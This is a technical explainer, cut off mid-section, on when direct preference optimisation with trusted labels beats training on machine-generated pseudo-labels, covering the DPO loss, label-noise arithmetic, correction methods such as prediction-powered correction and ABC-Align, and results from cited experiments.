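# When direct preference optimisation with trusted labels outperforms training on pseudo-labelled preferences

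## Direct preference optimisation and where its labels come from

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the change is measured against a frozen copy of the model called the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict human choices. They then let the language model write answers and adjust it towards those the reward model scores highly. Classic RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO needs two (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference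 Optimization*).

In 2026, DPO is used alongside reinforcement learning in the later stages of training. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes as a standard tool for reasoning models. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the open models that used DPO, and rates DPO as a path to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model".

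Preference labels can come from people, which is slow and costs money, from an answer key for mathematics, or from a set of written tests for code. Where none of these is available, a machine can guess the labels. A guessed label used in training as if it were true is called a pseudo-label. Pseudo-labels cost less, so a developer can have a hundred times as many of them, but some will be wrong. Whether using them beats DPO on trusted labels alone depends on the task, the quality of the guesses, the starting model and how many trusted labels the developer already has.

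### From imitation to comparison

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers show the model prompts with good answers and adjust its parameters to make those answers more probable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The SFT model normally becomes the reference for DPO (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Unlike preference pairs, SFT examples contain no bad answers, so they carry no direct information about what to avoid.

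Turning comparisons into a training signal takes some assumption about how choices arise. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden numerical quality, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

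Here $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. The better answer's chance rises to 73% when the rewards differ by 1, and to 95% when they differ by 3. So the model allows for some disagreement among judges, provided that they disagree mostly about answers with similar rewards.

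RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution, $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the reference's probability for each answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it hopeless to compute. But Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around to express the reward through the model:

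$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the factor $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is the log-ratio of each answer. For the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, that is $h_\theta(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Putting $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

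$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The sum runs over all $N$ pairs in the dataset, $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts, and logarithms are natural. The developer sets $\beta$, and larger values keep the model closer to the reference.

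An answer's implicit reward is $\beta\,h_\theta(x,y)$, the log-ratio times the constant. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$.

### One pair worked through

Partway through training with $\beta = 0.1$, a pair might have a log-ratio of +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The trained model then gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference does, and the rejected answer about a twentieth. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is $-\log 0.62$, or about 0.47. When training began, the model and reference were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was $\log 2$, about 0.69.

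Rafailov and colleagues also worked out how hard each pair pushes on the parameters. The push is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.38 for this pair. It fades as the margin grows, and it is strongest where the model ranks the two answers the wrong way round. Now swap the marks on the same pair. The margin becomes −0.5, the loss rises to 0.97, the weight rises to 0.62, and the update works to undo what training has achieved. A wrong label on a pair that the model already ranks correctly therefore pushes harder than the right label would have. (Some variants of the loss damp this.)

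The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.47, even though the chosen answer would now be less probable than before training. Lambert points to a training run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened while the probability of the chosen answers could still fall.

### The label and the answers

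A method that uses pseudo-labels can change both the preference labels and the answers being compared. He, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Ultra-DPO*. Standard DPO uses true preferences between answers collected in advance, while RLHF uses answers the current model has just written, with a reward model's scores as pseudo-labels. Fresh answers show the mistakes the model makes now, which an old dataset may not contain.

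The choice of answers can by itself make a good deal of difference. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares the results of training one base model with DPO on several datasets that differed in how the two answers for each prompt were picked. A large language model stood in for human annotators. Random picking raised the average over four benchmarks by 0.046, from 0.506, while MaxMin, a rule that picks answers at the extremes, raised it by 0.111. Researchers who change both the annotator and the answers can therefore easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

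The annotator is whatever produces the pseudo-labels. Six sorts recur in the literature:

- A small classifier learns from a few hundred gold labels and marks all the remaining pairs, as in the work of Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, who go from 500 labels to 50,000.
- The model in training can score both answers itself, for instance by their implicit rewards, an idea that Rafailov and colleagues left as an open question at the end of their paper.
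- An AI judge, usually a stronger model, compares the two answers or rates each of them.
- The identity of the writer can settle the mark before anyone reads a word, as when an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model counts as chosen over one from its 0.6-billion-parameter sibling.
- A majority vote treats the most frequent final answer among many sampled solutions as correct.
- Generated tests extend the vote to code: Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, have one model invent inputs, run many candidate programs on them and take the most common output as the expected one.

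### How golden a gold label is

A gold label is a label that a study treats as true. The reasons for trusting it vary considerably, as two frequently used datasets show.

UltraFeedback contains no human preference labels. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each one. GPT-4 then rated the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. According to the data appendix of *SP^2DPO* (2026), the binarised version that many DPO experiments use takes the answer with the highest overall score as the chosen one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one, so the rejected answer may be nearly as good as the chosen one or much worse. "Gold-label DPO" on this dataset therefore means DPO on preferences derived from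 GPT-4's ratings, and an annotator with perfect label accuracy (the share of pseudo-labels that match the gold ones) would only have reproduced GPT-4's judgements.

GPT-4's opinion is a reasonable stand-in for a person's. Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. The students could mark ties, so random marking would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 54.7% to 58.1% for any two students.

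Crowdworkers labelled the preferences in HH-RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked them to talk with Anthropic's models and choose between two possible replies at each turn. Workers picked the more helpful reply on the helpfulness task, while on the harmlessness task they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The core collection has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, and later rounds added about 76,000 more. The researchers dropped comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest preference, but they did not screen workers by their agreement with others.

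For this dataset, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, on a sample of about 320 comparisons. On that sample, their largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Galatolo and Beloucif cite the 63% as the agreement between annotators, which it does not measure, and treat it as a ceiling for machine labels. Two reward models listed by Cui and colleagues exceed it, matching the human choice on 71% and 72% of the helpfulness comparisons. This is possible because a model that has learned the whole crowd's habits can predict its labels better than one outsider can.

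Human agreement also depends on who does the labelling. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement among the screened contractors who labelled its training data and 77.3% among a separate group who labelled none of it. HH-RLHF's labels are noisier, probably because of how Anthropic recruited and instructed its workers. This matters when comparing methods on the dataset, because gold-label DPO trains on many labels that another person would have reversed, and an annotator that disagrees with a gold label is sometimes right.

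Labels are more reliable for mathematics and code, because solutions can be checked without judgement. In both, Jiao and colleagues count a solution as correct if it passes every test. For a mathematics problem, the only test is whether the final answer matches the key, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right number still counts as correct.

### Four different contests

Researchers who announce that pseudo-labels beat gold labels, or lose to them, may have run quite different experiments.

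The cleanest comparison keeps the same pairs and changes only the labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats UltraFeedback's labels as correct and swaps them on each pair with a probability of 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30%, using the same random seed for every method. This isolates the effect of labelling errors. Gold labels should win, so the useful result is the size of the gap. However, random swaps are an easier test than real annotators' errors, which follow patterns. Frankel and colleagues mention that AI judges are known to favour long and flattering answers, and a model can learn a pattern much more readily than it can learn noise.

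Another design gives both methods the same number of gold labels but lets one add pseudo-labelled data, as someone with a fixed annotation budget and many unlabelled pairs could do. Galatolo and Beloucif trained one model by DPO directly on 500 gold pairs from HH-RLHF. For a second model, they trained a classifier on the same 500 pairs, used it to label 50,000 pairs, and ran DPO on those. With Qwen 3 14B as the base model, the second model won 47.0% of the judged comparisons and lost 28.6%. It was also trained on a hundred times as many prompts and answers, so the result shows that the extra data helped despite its labelling errors, but not that the classifier's labels were as good as the gold ones.

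Some studies pool the two kinds of data instead. Frankel and colleagues define a pooled baseline that weights every example equally, so 500 gold labels among 50,000 pseudo-labels make up only 1% of the loss.

Galatolo and Beloucif then gave the gold side all 50,000 labels and left the classifier with its 500. With pseudo-labels, the same 14-billion-parameter model now won 31.6% of comparisons and lost 65.6%, which reversed the earlier result even though the annotator had not changed. The crossover point, the number of gold labels above which gold-label DPO wins, lies somewhere between the two budgets, and they searched for it by giving the gold side 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 labels in turn. A paper that tests a single budget can therefore favour either method, depending on which side of the crossover that budget falls.

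Results are hardest to interpret when the answers change along with the labels. Jiao and colleagues sample solutions from the model being trained, grade them with pseudo-tests, and pair those that pass with those that fail. If a model trained this way beats one trained with DPO on older pairs from another source, part of the gain may come from the fresh solutions. A control that graded the same solutions with the real answer key would settle the question.

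### How researchers keep score

The usual measure for mathematics is accuracy, the share of problems where the model's final answer is right. For code it is pass@1, the share of problems where a single program from the model passes the benchmark's tests. Chat prompts have no answer key, so researchers report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The judge is now usually another language model.

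A win rate can depend on the judge, the prompt and how ties are counted. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries of Reddit posts with summaries from an RLHF model. DPO won 47% of the time when they asked GPT-4 only which summary was better, 54% when they also asked it about conciseness, and 58% when humans judged. Galatolo and Beloucif often report wins and ties added together. In one of their runs with Gemma 3 4B, the pseudo-labelled model scored 60.8% this way, but 28.0 points of that were ties, and the model lost more often (39.2%) than it won (32.8%).

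In chat studies, though, "accuracy" usually means the share of held-out pairs in which the model's implicit reward ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. This takes little compute to measure, but it doesn't always track the quality of what the model writes. When He and colleagues ran gold-label DPO on HH-RLHF, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving as the model moved away from its reference, while its win rate against that reference peaked and then fell.

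## When a few correct labels beat many imperfect ones

In Galatolo and Beloucif's experiments on HH-RLHF, training on 50,000 pseudo-labels worked better than training on 500 gold labels but worse than training on 50,000 gold labels. Such a reversal is expected because small gold datasets and large pseudo-labelled ones lead to different errors. With few gold labels, the model learns the quirks of the particular pairs in the dataset, and each further label reduces this error. A large pseudo-labelled dataset causes very little of this error, but it trains the model towards the annotator's preferences. Where those differ from the gold preferences, more pseudo-labels don't help.

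### The two errors in one formula

At every training step, DPO averages over pairs to compute a gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters. The ideal gradient would average over every pair the developer could have collected, all with gold labels. Frankel and colleagues measure how far a real gradient lies from the ideal one by its mean squared error, which is the squared distance between the two, averaged over possible draws of the data. For $n$ gold labels alone and $N$ pseudo-labels alone, their formula gives

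$$E_{\text{gold}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad E_{\text{pseudo}} = B^2 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

The variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ describe how much the gradient differs from one pair to the next, under gold labels and pseudo-labels respectively. (This $\sigma$ has nothing to do with the logistic function.) The bias $B$ is the distance from the ideal gradient that would remain even with unlimited pseudo-labels. Setting the two errors equal gives the crossover point:

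$$n^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{B^2 + \sigma_f^2/N}$$

Suppose both variances are 1, the squared bias is 0.001 and the developer has 50,000 pseudo-labels. The error from training on them is 0.00102, the same as from training on about 980 gold labels. Another 50,000 pseudo-labels would raise this crossover only to 990, and adding more could never raise it past 1,000. The table gives the crossover for other values.

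| Squared bias | 5,000 pseudo-labels | 50,000 pseudo-labels | 500,000 pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3,333 | 8,333 | 9,804 |
| 0.001 | 833 | 980 | 998 |
| 0.01 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

If the annotator has no bias, collecting ten times as many pseudo-labels helps as much as collecting ten times as many gold labels. If the squared bias is 0.01, a hundred gold labels are as good as half a million pseudo-labels.

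Frankel and colleagues derived the errors for the data batches in a single training step. Applying them to whole datasets is reasonable at the start of training, but the bias and variances change as the model learns. A developer also can't know $B$ without some gold labels to compare against. So the formula explains why a crossover exists and what moves it, but it is much less useful for predicting where the crossover will fall in a particular project.

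### Mistakes at random

Suppose an annotator has label accuracy $q$ and its mistakes are independent of the answers' content. When DPO begins, every margin is 0, so a wrong label gives a gradient of the same size as the right label would, but in the opposite direction. If 60 of 100 labels are right, the 40 wrong ones cancel 40 of the right ones on average, leaving the gradient of 20 correct labels. In general, the average gradient is multiplied by $2q-1$ and keeps its direction as long as $q > 1/2$.

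The noise doesn't shrink with it. A developer could restore the gradient's length by dividing it by $2q-1$, but that would multiply the variance by $1/(2q-1)^2$. The resulting error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N(2q-1)^2}$$

which is what $N(2q-1)^2$ gold labels would give. At 60% accuracy, 50,000 pseudo-labels therefore carry roughly the signal of 2,000 gold ones. They are worth 32,000 at 90% accuracy and 18,000 at 80%, but only 500 at 55%.

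This rough calculation describes only the first steps of training. Once the model has learned to rank some pairs correctly, wrong labels on those pairs produce larger gradients than right ones.

The figure of 2,000 also disagrees with the crossover formula, which counts the shrinkage of the gradient as bias. At 60% accuracy the average gradient is a fifth as long as the ideal one, so $B$ is four-fifths of the ideal gradient's length, and the formula can put the crossover far below 2,000. But when the mistakes are purely random, the gradient still points in the right direction, and longer steps or more of them can make up for its shortness, so 2,000 is the better estimate.

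### Mistakes that lean one way

Another annotator might also be right on 80% of pairs, but make all its mistakes by choosing the longer answer when the shorter one is better. These wrong labels all train the model to prefer longer answers, as do many of the right ones, so the errors don't cancel out the way random errors would. With ten times as many pseudo-labels, the model would learn this preference more precisely. Label accuracy is 80% in both cases, so a developer can't use it to tell which kind of annotator they have.

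Using a formula to correct an AI judge for a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can make the judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports an example from Nectar, a dataset with seven answers per prompt, ranked by GPT-4. Longer answers did tend to rank higher in Nectar, and correcting the judge for length reduced its recall of the two best answers from 0.58 to 0.52. Gold labels let a developer measure an annotator's bias instead of assuming it.

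### Pooling the labels

The easiest way to use both kinds of label is to pool them with equal weights, but the gold labels are too few to remove much of the annotator's bias. If the developer in the numerical example above adds 1,000 gold labels to the 50,000 pseudo-labels, the error of the pooled gradient is 0.00098, hardly better than the 0.00100 from gold labels alone. With 2,000 gold labels, the gold-only error falls to 0.00050 while the pooled error is 0.00094, so adding the pseudo-labels nearly doubles the error.

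Frankel and colleagues observed this kind of harm when they trained reward models on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. Their loss has the same Bradley–Terry form as DPO's, although they did not use DPO itself. They kept the gold labels on 5% of the training pairs, or about 3,900, and used other reward models to label the rest. The model trained on gold labels alone ranked 66% of held-out pairs correctly. Adding the pseudo-labelled pairs raised this to 71% when the pseudo-labels were 82% accurate, and to 68% when they were 74% accurate. It lowered the result to 64% when the pseudo-labels were 66% accurate, and to 55% when they came from an untrained model and were 50% accurate.

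The 66% annotator supplied about 74,000 labels. If its mistakes had been random, these would have been worth about 7,600 gold labels, twice the actual number of gold labels. But its labels made the model worse, so the mistakes were probably biased in one direction. Frankel and colleagues say that at least one of their annotators disagreed with people mainly over style, such as verbosity and formatting.

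### Correcting the annotator with gold labels

A more careful developer has the annotator label the gold pairs too, and uses the comparison to correct the training. This gives three gradients: $g_{\text{gold}}$ from the $n$ gold pairs with their gold labels, $g_{\text{pseudo}}^{\,n}$ from the same pairs with pseudo-labels, and $g_{\text{pseudo}}^{\,N}$ from the remaining $N$ pairs. Prediction-powered correction combines them as

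$$g = g_{\text{gold}} + \lambda\,\big(g_{\text{pseudo}}^{\,N} - g_{\text{pseudo}}^{\,n}\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. If all the pairs come from the same source, the two pseudo-labelled gradients are equal on average, however bad the annotator is. Their difference therefore adds no bias. What it can do is remove noise. If the gold pairs happen to include too many cooking questions, this distorts $g_{\text{gold}}$ and $g_{\text{pseudo}}^{\,n}$ in similar ways, and the subtraction cancels part of the distortion.

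Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, applied this correction to image generators, with $\lambda = N/(n+N)$. They showed that it amounts to editing the labels. Write a label as 1 if the first image is better and 0 if the second is. Pairs without a gold label keep their pseudo-label $\hat z$. On a pair with gold label $z$, the training target becomes

$$\hat z + \frac{n+N}{n}\,(z - \hat z)$$

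Where the annotator was right, the gold label changes nothing. With 1,250 gold labels and 3,750 pseudo-labels, the fraction is 4, so if the annotator wrote 0 and a person wrote 1, the target is 4. Each mistake that the gold labels expose stands in for similar ones on pairs that nobody checked. (In the actual training runs each batch contained equal numbers of both kinds of pair, which made the factor 2 and $\lambda$ one half.)

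The annotator for the main experiment was Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes both text and images. Its labels matched 83% of the human labels. The table shows the PickScore results for two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. PickScore is a model that predicts which images people will like.

| Labels used for DPO | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 gold | 21.76 | 22.57 |
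| 1,250 gold and 3,750 pseudo, pooled | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 gold and 3,750 pseudo, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 gold | 21.88 | 22.84 |

By this measure, pooling barely helped, while training on the corrected labels did as well as training on four times as many gold labels. The scores varied by less than 0.02 across random seeds. Pham and colleagues had also used PickScore to select the training pairs, which makes it a slightly worrying measure, but the correction kept its advantage on an unfiltered sample. Human raters favoured the correction less strongly than the scores suggest. Excluding ties, they preferred the corrected model's images to the pooled model's 54.1% of the time. On a second dataset, where the annotator agreed with 93% of the human labels, the correction improved PickScore by only 0.02 to 0.03 over pooling.

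Pham and colleagues then varied the type of mistake in the pseudo-labels. The correction helped most when the pseudo-labels came from real models or favoured cartoon-like images over photorealistic ones, and less when the mistakes were random label flips. Label smoothing, a change to the loss designed for random mistakes, did worse than the correction on the Qwen labels.

The correction helped least in self-training, where the annotator is the model being trained. It raised the PickScore from 21.79 to 21.84 there, and from 21.71 to 21.91 with the Qwen annotator. A model that has trained on the gold pairs tends to agree with their labels, so $z-\hat z$ is close to zero on the pairs used to measure its errors, even though it can still be wrong on other pairs. Pham and colleagues call this "double-dipping". A small classifier trained on the gold labels should have the same problem, unless the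 developer holds out some gold labels from training and uses those for the correction.

### Gold pairs from somewhere else

The correction assumes that gold and pseudo-labelled pairs come from the same source. But a developer may have human labels on answers from older models and want pseudo-labels on answers from the current one. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) handle this in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* by giving more weight to gold pairs whose answers are more likely under the current model than under the model that wrote them. They get the weights from a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart.

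They also bound how far the trained model's average reward can fall below that of the best model. Leaving out constants, and under fairly strong assumptions, the sharper version of the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\varepsilon_w$$

Here $\nu$ is the rate at which the annotator disagrees with people, and $\varepsilon_w$ is the error in the estimated weights. The disagreement rate multiplies the gold-label term, so halving it halves the number of gold labels needed to keep that term the same. If the weights are exact, the last term is zero.

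Xia and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They deliberately biased the annotator, a small Qwen3 model, towards longer summaries, which left its labels 63.1% accurate. Their gold labels came from another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, instead of people. With gold labels on 5% of 14,764 prompts, the pooled model beat the reference summaries 67.1% of the time and the corrected model 69.5%. With 10%, the pooled model won 67.9% of the time and the corrected model 73.4%, which was higher than the 72.5% the pooled model reached with 30% gold labels. DPO with gold labels for all prompts reached 81.6%. Claude Haiku judged all these comparisons. When a GPT model judged instead, the corrected model's lead at 5% was only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error.

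This shows that correcting beats pooling when the annotator is biased, but not that the pseudo-labels helped, because Xia and colleagues never trained on the same gold labels alone. At 20% gold labels, they had about 2,950. The other 11,800 labels were 63% accurate, and even if their errors had been random, they would have been only as informative as about 800 gold labels.

### How much a correction can save

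Prediction-powered correction pays for its lack of bias with a limit on how much noise it can remove. With the best choice of $\lambda$ and unlimited pseudo-labels, the error of the corrected gradient is

$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the gold and pseudo-labelled gradients on the same pair. Frankel and colleagues call this a variance floor. It falls only when the developer adds gold labels or finds a better annotator.

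At the start of DPO, a correct pseudo-label gives the same gradient as the gold label and a wrong one gives its opposite, so $\rho$ is roughly $2q-1$. An annotator with 80% label accuracy then has a correlation of 0.6, and the correction can make 1,000 gold labels as useful as about 1,560. The equivalent figure is 2,780 at 90% accuracy and only 1,040 at 60%. These gains are small compared with using the pseudo-labels directly when the mistakes are random, since 50,000 pseudo-labels at 80% accuracy are then as useful as 18,000 gold labels. The correction protects against systematic mistakes, but a developer whose annotator doesn't make them loses much of the pseudo-labels' value by using it.

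(By the same arithmetic, an annotator with 83% accuracy should have stretched Pham and colleagues' 1,250 gold labels to no more than about 2,200. Their corrected model instead matched DPO on 5,000. Either their training benefited from the extra images in some way that the theory leaves out, or PickScore is too blunt to separate the two.)

The factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$ also appears in a theorem about testing models. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider estimating the share of questions that a model answers correctly from a few gold verdicts and unlimited verdicts from an AI judge. They prove that no unbiased estimate can increase the effective number of gold verdicts by more than this factor. If the judge agrees with the gold verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge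 can reduce the number of gold verdicts needed by at most half.

Dorner and colleagues checked this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. The factor stayed below two, with two exceptions. It exceeded two when strong judges assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and slightly exceeded two for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 when judges gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

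A judge's high agreement with gold labels does not guarantee that fewer gold labels are needed. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves every answer agrees with the gold labels 95% of the time but provides no information. Preference pairs avoid this problem if the two answers appear in random order. The annotator's accuracy then determines how strongly its labels correlate with the gold labels, and it needs to be about 85% accurate to double the effective number of gold labels.

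The theorem concerns measuring a score and doesn't limit how well a model can be trained. Dorner and colleagues also point out that a judge can save more labels where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. The theorem covers only unbiased estimates, so it doesn't rule out larger savings from methods that accept a little bias.

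### Accepting some bias

ABC-Align, the method of Frankel and colleagues, gives the three gradients adjustable weights:

$$g = a\,g_{\text{gold}} + b\,g_{\text{pseudo}}^{\,N} + (1-a-b)\,g_{\text{pseudo}}^{\,n}$$

The bias of this combination is $(1-a)B$. Prediction-powered correction fixes $a$ at 1 and so has no bias, while training on pseudo-labels alone means $a=0$ and $b=1$. With very many pseudo-labels, the best value of $a$ is

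$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + (1-\rho^2)\,\sigma^2/n}$$

It approaches 1 when the annotator is badly biased or gold labels are plentiful. It approaches 0 when the annotator is good and there are few gold labels, and in that case the developer should mostly trust the pseudo-labels.

In the earlier example, with 1,000 gold labels, 50,000 pseudo-labels and a correlation of 0.6, the best $a$ is about 0.61.

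| Way of using the labels | Mean squared error of the gradient |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 0.00102 |
| Gold labels alone | 0.00100 |
| Pooled | 0.00098 |
| Prediction-powered correction | 0.00065 |
| ABC-Align with the best weights | 0.00040 |

The bias is unknown in real training, so ABC-Align estimates the quantities it needs from the gold pairs and adjusts $a$ and $b$ after every step. It splits each gold batch in half so that noise in one half isn't mistaken for bias in the other.

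Frankel and colleagues first tested ABC-Align on artificial data, with 50 gold labels, 5,000 pseudo-labels and a reward that depended on 20 features. This is their only experiment that includes training on an annotator's labels alone as a full baseline. While the annotator's bias was small, pseudo-labels alone did about as well as ABC-Align, which did better than gold labels alone. But even the most biased annotator would have ranked roughly 93% of pairs correctly, judging by the sizes given for the true reward and the bias.

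In the Skywork experiment, ABC-Align scored 76% with the annotator at 82% label accuracy, 78% with the one at 74% and 73% with the one at 66%. Prediction-powered correction scored 72%, 71% and 70% with the same annotators. But ABC-Align also reached 71% with the untrained annotator, five points above gold labels alone, even though that annotator labels at chance level and the theory predicts no gain from it. Some of ABC-Align's advantage must therefore come from something other than the information in the annotator's labels, perhaps a regularising effect of the extra data, and this may be true of the other results.

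Frankel and colleagues tested DPO by training all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback. They kept the original labels on 5%, 10% or 30% of about 60,000 pairs and made pseudo-labels for the rest by flipping 10% of the true labels at random. The scores measure accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Method | 5% gold labels | 30% gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Pooled | 0.67 | 0.70 |
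| Prediction-powered correction | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| ABC-Align | 0.72 | 0.75 |

With 10% gold labels, training on those labels alone scored 0.66, pooling them with pseudo-labels scored 0.68, and prediction-powered correction scored 0.71. The pseudo-labels helped at every budget, even without correction, and ABC-Align with 5% gold labels did better than gold-label DPO with 30%.

The pseudo-labels were less useful than the calculation for random mistakes suggests. By that calculation, the roughly 55,000 pseudo-labels at the 5% setting, which were 90% accurate, should be as useful as about 35,000 gold labels. Yet the pooled model scored a point below DPO trained on about 17,000 gold labels. Frankel and colleagues did not run DPO on the pseudo-labels alone, so the experiment can't show at what point one source starts to outperform the other. Because it flips labels at random, it also doesn't test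 pooling on the kind of mistake that harms it most.

Their mathematics experiment used the same model on school-level word problems in the style of GSM8K, a standard arithmetic benchmark, but replaced DPO with GRPO. This reinforcement-learning method samples several solutions to each problem (eight here) and moves the model towards those that score above their group's average. An answer check scored the solutions to 5%, 10% or 30% of the problems, and a less reliable reward model scored the rest. With ABC-Align, the model solved 72.1% of the test problems at the 5% share and 75.2% at the 30% share. Prediction-powered correction scored 1.5 to 2 points lower, and both pooling and gold labels alone scored lower still. This experiment also had no run that used only the reward model's scores.

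## How the loss function reacts to wrong labels

Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. When the model already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label therefore produces a larger gradient than the right one. Swapping the labels adds the margin to the loss and multiplies the weight by $e^{\text{margin}}$. At a margin of 0.5 the weight rises only from 0.38 to 0.62, but at a margin of 2 it rises from 0.12 to 0.88, so one wrong label cancels about seven right ones on similar pairs.

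Some of the pairs that the model ranks differently from their labels are correctly labelled but hard, and the extra weight on them is useful. But as the model improves, wrong labels account for a larger share of these pairs.

If an annotator mislabels 20% of a large group of similar pairs at random, training widens the margin on the group until it reaches $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. At that margin, each correct label has a gradient weight of 0.2 and each wrong one has 0.8, so the gradients from the two sets cancel and the margin stops growing. The model still ranks these pairs correctly, but with less confidence than it should.

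### Margins without a limit

This balance depends on the model treating similar pairs alike. A large model can often tell them apart, and each pair usually appears in the dataset with only one label. If some setting of the parameters ranks every training pair as its label requires, the pairs are separable and plain DPO has no finite best margin. The loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.13 at a margin of 2 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, but never reaches zero. Pushing the loss towards zero on every pair means memorising the wrong labels along with the right ones, although a developer who stops after one pass through the data will stop before that happens.

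In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out that if one answer beats another in every recorded comparison, fitting the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. The optimal model then gives the loser zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. With only one or two comparisons per pair, the data will often look unanimous even if people prefer the winner only 80% of the time. In a toy problem with three possible answers, each compared once with each of the others, DPO always ended up putting all its probability on the answer that won twice. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suspect that RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite.

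### Three changes to the loss

Conservative DPO (cDPO) applies label smoothing. It treats every label as if it had a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, and mixes the loss for the label with the loss for its opposite:

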